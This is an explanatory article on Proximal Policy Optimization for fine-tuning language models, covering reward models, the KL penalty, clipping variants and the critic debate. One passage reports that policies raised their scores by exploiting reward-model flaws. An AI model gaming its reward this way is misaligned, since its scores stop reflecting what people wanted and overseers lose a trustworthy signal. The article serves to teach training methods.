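# Proximal Policy Optimization as the baseline for fine-tuning language models

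## How PPO is used to fine-tune a language model

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives scores for them and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) for simulated robots and Atari games. Two years later, an OpenAI team applied it to language models, and it became the usual way to fit them to human preferences. Researchers have since proposed many methods that are simpler and use less compute, but they still tend to compare their results with PPO's.

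A language model normally goes through two stages of training before PPO. Pretraining on a large body of text teaches it to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to copy example answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that SFT does not distinguish between an invented fact and a slightly unusual synonym. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own answers, so a person or a program has to grade them.

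### Text generation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning requires defining the states, actions and rewards. *Start Classifying* (2026), a paper on value models, gives the usual setup for language models, in which the state is the prompt plus every token generated so far and the action is the next token. The policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability, is then the language model. The version of GPT-2 in OpenAI's first experiments had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it had 50,257 possible actions at every step.

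The environment does little more than append the chosen token to the text, and the longer text is the next state. Outside material enters between actions only when the model works as an agent, for instance when it runs a command on a computer and receives the output.

The reward usually comes once, after the last token. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, gave no score to partial summaries. They set the discount factor to 1, so that the final reward counts as much for an early token as for a late one. Their target was a summary of fewer than 48 tokens. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used reinforcement learning alone to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose responses could reach 65,536 tokens later in training and were still scored at the end. Training has to work out which tokens deserve credit for the reward, and PPO uses a separate network, the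 value model, to do this.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its set-up as a bandit, in which the policy gives one response to a prompt, receives one reward for the whole response, and the episode ends. The same training run can also be described token by token, which is how PPO calculates its updates.

### Where the score comes from

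A single training run in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used 2 million responses, and people cannot grade responses at that rate. Researchers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second network, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then grades the responses.

People are also poor at giving absolute marks. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, so they asked for a choice between several responses. The standard way back from choices to scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

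$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. A gap of 2 raises the probability to 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices that people made. The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B, and each training step moves the two scores to reduce it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that only the gaps between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the predictions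 the same, so a raw score of 3 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that their labellers' own example answers averaged 0.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number. PPO maximises this number, though it is only a decent proxy for human judgement. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other labellers about 70% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

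For some tasks, a program can check the answer and assign what is called a verifiable reward. In mathematics, DeepSeek-AI gave R1-Zero a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. It ran the model's code against test cases and added a reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. It did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in large runs, it had seen policies raise their scores by exploiting the reward model's flaws. However, it left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check, and a check on the final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 still relied on reward models for general helpfulness.

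The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats the two kinds of reward as separate parts of current practice, with preference tuning used largely for style and qualities that are hard to measure, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards used to improve performance where answers can be checked. PPO can use either, since it only requires the reward to be a number.

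### One training step

*HetRL* (2025), a paper on spreading this kind of training over mixed hardware, divides a PPO step into six tasks. The first task generates text. The reward, reference and value models then each process that text, which they can do in parallel, and the last two tasks are model updates. One response with invented numbers is enough to illustrate these tasks.

First, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. Each complete response is called a rollout. This stage needs no human-written answers, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for PPO had no labels. For example, the reward model might give one response a score of 1.2.

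Next comes a deduction for drift. The reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning, computes how probable it would have made the same response. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In words: sample responses from the policy, ask of each one how many times likelier the policy makes it than the reference model does, take the logarithm, and average. In symbols, for a prompt $x$, responses $y$, policy $\pi$ and reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

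$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the KL divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.5)$, or about 0.19. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the distributions changes the value (here to about 0.22), so it is not a true distance.

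Training does not compute this average exactly. It subtracts the log-ratio of the response at hand, which equals the KL divergence on average. Ziegler and colleagues define the full reward as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of drift. If the policy makes the example response 55 times likelier than the reference model does, the log-ratio is about 4. With $\beta = 0.05$ the deduction is 0.2, which leaves a reward of 1.0. The log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, so Ouyang and colleagues charge the penalty token by token, and only the reward model's score waits until the end.

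The third pass runs the value model, or critic, which predicts at each point in the response the reward still to come. If it predicts 0.7 from the prompt alone and the response earns 1.0, the response did 0.3 better than expected. In the simplest calculation, this difference is the advantage of the first token. Later tokens get their advantages from later predictions. Subtracting the prediction matters because a reward of 1.0 is better than expected on a hard prompt but worse than expected on an easy one.

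The policy update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative advantage. Generating new responses takes time, so it is useful to take several update steps on the same batch. Standard policy-gradient methods, which are simpler than PPO, take one step per batch; Schulman and colleagues found that more than one often led to destructively large changes. PPO adds a clip, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction in the direction the advantage favours. Lambert describes one to four steps per batch as common practice. The clip measures change from the policy that sampled the current batch, while the KL penalty measures change from the reference model, which stays fixed for the whole run in the basic recipe.

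Last, the value model trains on the same batch to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) presents the whole loop in eight lines of pseudocode.

### Four models in memory

The standard set-up, as *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes it, needs at least four models:

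| Model | Job | During PPO | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Trains | SFT model |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen | SFT model |
| Reward model | Gives each finished response one score | Frozen | Language model fitted to preferences beforehand |
| Value model | Predicts the coming reward at each token | Trains | Reward model |

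If each of the four models has 7 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 56 gigabytes. The two models being trained need much more memory, because the software also stores a gradient and usually some running averages for every parameter it changes. *Efficient RLHF* skipped full fine-tuning with PPO because of its "extreme cost" and instead trained small add-on matrices, a technique called LoRA.

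The four models need not be the same size. Stiennon and colleagues used the same size for the policy, reward model and value model. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) measured how much time and memory it takes to train the value model, or critic, by comparing ordinary PPO with a variant that leaves the critic frozen. On eight A100 GPUs, a step took 582 seconds with critic training and 421 without, and the peak memory reserved on each GPU fell from 32.4 to 23.0 gigabytes. The critic's total use of time and memory is larger than these savings, because the frozen critic still sat in memory and made predictions. According to the paper, a critic as large as the policy accounts for half of a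 step's computation, excluding generation.

The original recipe uses four models, but later projects often use fewer. A verifiable reward makes the reward model unnecessary. Lambert notes that many reasoning projects also turn off the KL penalty, in which case they don't need the reference model either. The value model is then the only network left besides the policy, which makes it an obvious candidate to remove next.

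### From 2017 to 2026

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO, which had been used on robots and games, to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. With only 5,000 human comparisons, their model learned to continue a text in a requested style, and people preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Summarization worked less well, because even after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

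Stiennon and colleagues used the same method in 2020, with larger models, closer supervision of the labellers and a value model with its own parameters. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

The version that later work copied is InstructGPT, from Ouyang and colleagues in 2022. Its pipeline has three steps, and about 40 contractors supplied the human data:

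1. Fine-tune GPT-3 on example answers, with about 13,000 prompts.
2. Have labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt, on 33,000 prompts, and fit a reward model to the rankings. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.
3. Run PPO against the reward model on 31,000 further prompts.

Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The final recipe also mixed pretraining updates into PPO to recover performance lost on other benchmarks. Lambert writes that when ChatGPT appeared, it was common knowledge that it had been trained with a variant of PPO, and that many early efforts elsewhere built on that.

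Methods without a critic were already becoming more popular in 2024. One of them, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response with others to the same prompt. DeepSeek-R1 greatly accelerated the trend at the start of 2025. During GRPO training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026), the open-source community then largely abandoned critics, citing memory use, simplicity and unreliable value estimates. The evidence that PPO produced worse models was weaker than this shift suggests. In DeepSeek-AI's own comparison on a mathematics task, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after tuning. The main argument for GRPO was that it avoided that tuning and the extra critic network.

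Interest in critics returned in 2026. In April, *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reported that methods with a critic learn more from each sample. In July, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) noted that comparing responses in groups slows training when some agent runs take far longer than others, because each update has to wait for the whole group to finish. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) matched or exceeded group-based training with a single response per prompt, though only on mathematical and rubric-based rewards. *EasyPPO* (2026) traced much of PPO's instability to the critic's training, in particular to overlong responses and uneven noise in the rewards.

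Each of these papers promotes its own critic-based method, so their claims deserve some skepticism. Work on critic-free methods has also continued. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from NVIDIA, dropped both the critic and the groups and kept training stable for 6,000 updates on a small model. Wei and colleagues found no general winner in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO mostly led when each update used few responses, and GRPO tended to catch up as the batches grew.

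### What beating the baseline means

People call PPO a baseline in two senses: it was the default choice, and it is the method that a new one must beat. The first sense has fitted poorly since 2025, at least in open-source work. The second still holds, so whoever runs the comparison needs to tune PPO well, because beating a badly tuned PPO is weak evidence that the new method is better.

A new method beats PPO on a single metric if it scores higher. When several metrics are compared, it strictly beats PPO only if it does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The metrics might include the trained reward, the share of prompts on which human judges prefer the new model's response, accuracy on tasks outside the training set, drift from the reference model, and computing time. A method that does better on some metrics and worse on others may still be well worth using, but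 it has not beaten PPO in this strict sense.

In 2017, Schulman and colleagues counted wins on 49 Atari games in two ways. PPO won 30 games and a rival algorithm, ACER, won 18 on average score over all of training, which favours fast learning. ACER won 28 and PPO won 19 on average score over the last 100 episodes, which favours final performance.

PPO has no single result to beat, because each value of $\beta$ gives a different combination of reward and KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues plotted the two against each other and found that a policy free to drift further earned a higher reward but produced less natural text. The best points on this plot form a Pareto frontier, where no other setting improves one metric without worsening the other. If a new method gets more reward with more drift, PPO might have done the same with a smaller $\beta$. To beat PPO on both metrics, the method has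 to reach a point that PPO cannot reach at any setting.

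## Two limits on change: clipping and the KL penalty

PPO limits changes to the policy with clipping and a KL penalty. Researchers have changed or removed each without altering the other, so this section explains them separately, starting with the update that clipping modifies.

### From the policy gradient to the clipped objective

The plain policy gradient multiplies each sampled token's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability and averages over the batch:

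$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $a_t$ is the token, $s_t$ is the text before it, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage. The average is right only for tokens that the current policy sampled. After one step the policy has changed, so the batch comes from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

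The usual correction weights each token by its probability ratio, which is its probability now divided by its probability when the old policy sampled it:

$$r_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

If a token's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.13, its ratio $r_t$ is 1.3, and its advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is weighted by 1.3 because the new policy would choose the token 1.3 times as often. Training then maximises the average of $r_t\hat{A}_t$. Before the first step every ratio is 1, so the gradient of the ratio equals the gradient of the log-probability, and the first step is the same as a plain policy gradient step.

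The ratio corrects only the choice of the next token. The new policy would also have written different text up to that point, and the further it moves, the more this matters. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), therefore put a hard cap on the average KL divergence between the old and the new policy. Enforcing the cap takes second-order calculations that scale badly to large models. Schulman and colleagues got a similar effect by changing the objective itself:

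$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\min\left(r_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

The clip function leaves the ratio alone inside the range and replaces it with the nearer end outside. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Four cases cover what can happen once a token has left it:

| Token's probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
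|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.13 | 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 0.10 to 0.13 | 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the probability |
| 0.10 to 0.07 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| 0.10 to 0.07 | 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the probability |

In the first row, the minimum is the constant 1.2, so the gradient is zero. In the second row, the token has become more likely even though it did worse than expected, perhaps because an update aimed at other tokens also raised its probability. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability back down. Clipping therefore blocks updates that would move the token's probability further from the old policy, while still allowing corrections.

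Clipping does not strictly keep the ratio within the range. A token's gradient becomes zero only after its ratio has left the range, and updates for other tokens can then push the ratio further out because all tokens share the same parameters. On the first update of each batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, 0.76 with 0.1, and 0.70 with 0.3. Without any limit it was −0.39, because of a very poor result on one task. Having a clip therefore mattered much more than its width. These policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the result may not carry over to language models. In preference training, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) found that the clip made little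 difference.

### Rare and common tokens

The ratio measures relative change, which can be a poor guide to how much the policy has changed. If a rare token with a positive advantage goes from 0.001 to 0.003, its ratio is 3, and PPO blocks any further increase even though only 0.002 of probability has moved. If a common token goes from 0.80 to 0.95, its ratio is only 1.19, so PPO lets it continue even though 75 times as much probability has moved. A token that starts above about 0.83 can never reach the upper limit of 1.2, because its probability would have to exceed 1.

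The lower limit has the same problem. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.808, just inside the range, yet the combined probability of all the other tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.20.

The theory behind trust regions concerns total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single next-token choice it equals

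$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\,|r(a) - 1|\,\right]$$

PPO checks $|r-1|$ only for the token that the old policy sampled, which amounts to estimating an average from a single draw. That estimate is very noisy when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and most of them are rare.

Qi and colleagues also derive a guarantee for responses of $T$ tokens with rewards of magnitude at most $\xi$. The true improvement is at least the improvement that the ratio-weighted objective predicts, minus $2\xi T(T-1)D^2$, where $D$ is the largest total variation at any point in the text. For 1,000 tokens and rewards of at most 1, the deduction stays below 1 only if $D$ is below about 0.0007, but PPO's clip allows moves of 0.15, as noted above. The guarantee is a reason to limit total variation but gives little help in choosing the limit.

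Qi and colleagues tested whether this hurts training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, which uses the same clip, and switched the clip off only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The reward rose substantially faster. Most of the tokens that the ordinary clip blocked had probabilities below about 0.15, and many occurred where the policy had several plausible continuations and could learn a different way to solve the problem.

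### Wider limits, whole responses and absolute changes

The simplest fix is to raise the upper limit. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University kept the lower limit at 0.8 and raised the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012, which is still a small increase. The team wanted to prevent entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and in early runs it fell so quickly that the policy gave nearly identical responses to some prompts.

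The wider limit kept entropy up, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 36% to 38%. The team's five changes together raised it from 30% to 50%, so the wider limit accounts for a small part of DAPO's gain. The team added the changes in one order, and a different order might have changed how much each one appeared to contribute.

The DAPO team left the lower limit unchanged because they expected that loosening it would drive the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. Qi and colleagues tested removing each limit for tokens with probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but entropy then collapsed. Removing both worked best, which suggests that DAPO's looser upper limit fixes only half of the problem.

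Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, gave up on token ratios altogether. The reward belongs to the whole response, they argue, so the correction should too. Their method, GSPO, keeps the clipped minimum but replaces the token's ratio with

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The root turns the ratio into a geometric average over tokens, and such an average stays very close to 1. Their limits were 0.9997 and 1.0004. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the upper limit lets the probability of the whole response grow by a factor of about 1.5. For 10,000 tokens the factor is about 55, so the limit on the response as a whole loosens quickly with length. When GSPO clips, it drops the entire response.

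Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. After one update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response were different, and the token ratios fluctuated wildly. GRPO needed a workaround that reused the earlier choice of experts. GSPO trained stably without this and did better for the same compute, even though it clipped roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO.

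The clipping may matter more here than the reweighting that motivated it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a run on a similar model with GSPO's clip but without weighting responses by $s$. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped.

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), by Qi and colleagues, again tests each token separately. It blocks an update if the update moves the token away from the old policy and the divergence between the two policies exceeds a threshold. Computing the divergence over the full vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the sampled token's change in probability, $|\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{old}}|$. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* writes the same rule as PPO's clip with $\epsilon$ divided by the token's old probability. With a threshold of 0.1, DPPO allows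 the move from 0.001 to 0.003 and blocks the move from 0.80 to 0.95, the reverse of what PPO does. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. DPPO did, while methods without any limit collapsed, despite the very low learning rates usual in this kind of training. A much cruder rule, which blocked an update only when the advantage was negative and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, also prevented the collapse. It blocked at most 0.5% of updates.

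This is good evidence that reasoning training needs some limit, but weak evidence for DPPO over PPO. A fall of 0.5 always means a ratio of 0.5 or less, so PPO's clip would have blocked all of those updates too. The case for DPPO rests on its other comparisons. In five larger set-ups, it learned faster than GRPO with DAPO's wider limit and reached better final scores on AIME. *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, which has the same lead author, repeated the small test with a critic. PPO's reward collapsed and DPPO's did not, but DPPO also became unstable when the advantages relied on the critic's intermediate predictions.

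DPPO still uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update moves towards or away from the old policy. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) replaces this ratio check with a test derived from the divergence.

### When two engines disagree

IcePop addresses a different kind of gap between policies. Current training systems generate responses with an inference engine and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers and order their calculations differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to different experts, which widens the gap.

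*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ratios. The update ratio compares the training engine's probabilities before and after an update, and PPO's clip limits it. The mismatch ratio $k$ compares the training engine's probabilities with the inference engine's before any update. If the two engines always gave the same probabilities, $k$ would always be 1.

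In *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the Ling Team at Inclusion AI described IcePop, which it used to train a trillion-parameter model called Ring-1T. IcePop multiplies a token's update by $k$ if $k$ lies between 0.5 and 5, and otherwise drops the token. It still applies PPO's clip to the update ratio. Under plain GRPO, the mismatch and the size of the gradients both grew rapidly during Ring-1T's training, and IcePop largely stopped this. On a smaller model, IcePop finished about 6% ahead, in relative terms, of a method that only caps $k$.

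Yu and colleagues ran a more independent test, though they too had a method of their own to promote. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three random seeds each. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
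| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| Fixed cap on $k$ | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap that tightens for likelier tokens (Yu and colleagues' own method) | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

IcePop did better than using no correction on all three models, but its gain was large compared with the variation between seeds only on the first. GSPO removed the benefit of training on the first model but did well on the other two. The comparison does not include DPPO.

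Clipping itself may make the mismatch worse. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that in mixture-of-experts training, the gap between the engines grew faster when token-level clipping was tighter. Clipping whole responses did not have this effect.

Some recent comparisons no longer use PPO's clipped minimum. Wei and colleagues trained both PPO and GRPO with a single IcePop-style mask, which keeps a token if its probability is between 0.5 and 5 times the probability the inference engine gave it. Unlike the original clip, this mask also discards updates that would move a token's probability back toward the allowed range. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) treats PPO, DAPO and DPPO as special cases of one scheme and reports that results depend heavily on how a method measures and estimates divergence. Readers of a 2026 paper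 may therefore be able to infer from the name "PPO" that a method had a critic, but not which limit it used.

### The penalty in the reward and in the loss

None of these methods limits how far the policy moves over a whole run. For language models, the KL penalty does this by penalizing divergence from the frozen reference model. It is easy to confuse with the penalty that Schulman and colleagues tested in the original PPO paper as an alternative to clipping. That penalty has the same form but measures divergence from the policy that sampled the batch. Its best score on the robotics tasks was 0.74, against 0.82 for clipping.

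The 2017 paper also introduced an adaptive coefficient. The user picks a target divergence. After each policy update, the algorithm doubles $\beta$ if the measured divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, and halves it if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. Ziegler and colleagues adapted the idea to drift from the reference model, raising $\beta$ when drift was above the target and lowering it when drift was below. A fixed $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty but leaves the amount of drift open. Because the adaptive version aims for a chosen amount of drift, it makes it easier to compare two methods at equal drift.

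The KL penalty can be applied in the reward or in the objective. InstructGPT subtracted it from the reward, so it enters the advantages like any other reward and the critic learns to predict it. GRPO instead puts the penalty in the objective, as an estimate of the KL divergence, and differentiates that estimate directly. Both methods are meant to optimise the same quantity, but the second is easier to get wrong.

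Training has to estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. Write $y = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for the sampled token. Three estimators are in common use:

$$k_1 = -\log y, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log y)^2, \qquad k_3 = y - 1 - \log y$$

The first, $k_1$, is the log-ratio that the basic recipe subtracts from the reward. In the earlier example with two answers, where the policy's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the reference model's are 0.5 each, $k_1$ is 0.47 for the first answer and −0.92 for the second. Its average over the policy's samples equals the KL divergence, but single values can be negative, which a KL divergence never is. $k_3$ is 0.10 for the first answer and 0.58 for the second. It has the same average as $k_1$ but is never negative, which is why GRPO uses it.

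A correct average does not guarantee a correct gradient. The last column below shows the average slope that training gets by differentiating each estimator, where the slope is the rate at which the divergence rises as the first answer's probability goes up:

| Quantity | Average value | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.193 | 1.39 |
| $k_1$ | 0.193 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.172 | 1.39 |
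| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 1.88 |

The policy affects the average KL estimate both by changing the estimate for each answer and by changing how often each answer comes up. Differentiating the estimate alone leaves out the second effect. As a result, putting $k_1$ in the loss has no effect on average, so a run can appear to have a KL penalty and in practice have none. Putting $k_3$ in the loss gives the slope of the divergence measured in the other direction, from the reference to the policy. Deducting $k_1$ from the reward, as InstructGPT did, gives the correct slope of 1.39 as long as the samples come from the current policy.

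In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a related error in GRPO. Its samples come from the old policy, but its KL term lacks the probability ratio that would correct for this. If the old policy in the example still gave each answer a probability of 0.5, the uncorrected average of $k_3$ would be 0.34 instead of 0.19. Multiplying $k_3$ by $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ and differentiating the product corrects both the KL estimate and its gradient.

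It is unclear how much these errors hurt performance in practice. Zhang and colleagues' corrected method beat DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on AIME, but it also used a new form of clipping and a reference model that they updated from time to time, so the gain cannot be attributed to the KL correction alone.

### The policy that the penalty aims for

With the penalty included, and the clip left aside, training tries to maximise

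$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best possible policy has an exact formula, which Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, use as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$ into the objective gives $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

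Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards of 1, 2 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the reference probabilities by $e$, $e^2$ and $e^3$, which gives 1.36, 2.96 and 2.01. Dividing by their sum, 6.32, gives the new probabilities.

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | Average reward | KL divergence |
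|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 2.10 | 0.26 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 2.93 | 1.95 |

With $\beta = 1$, the second response is still the most likely, although the third has the highest reward, because the reference model gives the second a much higher probability. With $\beta = 0.25$, the rewards outweigh this difference and the third becomes the most likely. Dividing $\beta$ and every reward by four would leave the optimum unchanged, so a value of $\beta$ means little unless one also knows the scale of the rewards.

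Under the optimal policy, two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. If the reference model makes one nine times as likely as the other, so does the optimal policy. Pan and colleagues point out that the objective does not require the policy to cover all the good responses, and a policy can score well while concentrating on a few.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. PPO only moves the policy towards $\pi^*$, using sampled responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead uses the formula for $\pi^*$ to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

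### One update and the whole run

The clip cannot replace the penalty. Every ratio resets to 1 with each new batch, so the clip doesn't limit how far the policy can move over thousands of updates. Even if no token's probability ever rose by more than 20% in a batch, a probability of 0.01 could reach 0.38 after 20 batches.

The KL penalty bounds the optimal policy's total drift from the reference model. The penalty is zero for the reference model, so the optimal policy's expected reward must be higher than the reference model's by at least the optimal policy's own penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, that gain is at most 1, so the optimal policy's KL divergence cannot exceed $1/\beta$, which is 20 for $\beta = 0.05$. But the penalty does not stop a single bad update from wrecking the policy during training, so protecting against both total drift and bad updates requires clipping as well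 as the penalty.

### Reasoning training without the penalty

Much reasoning training now drops the KL penalty. *DAPO* argued that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, so holding it close makes no sense. The closed-form optimum also shows that a moderate penalty can keep a model from using the solutions that training was supposed to find. Suppose the reference model writes a correct solution once in a million attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy then writes that solution only about 2% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, but more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$.

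Verifiable rewards also weaken the case for the penalty, since there is no reward model whose flaws the policy can exploit. That does not explain every case, because the Ling Team set the coefficient to zero both in Ring-1T's reasoning stage and in its second stage, which used human feedback for writing, safety and general helpfulness. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), however, which describes a model for reading text in images, combines IcePop with a KL term.

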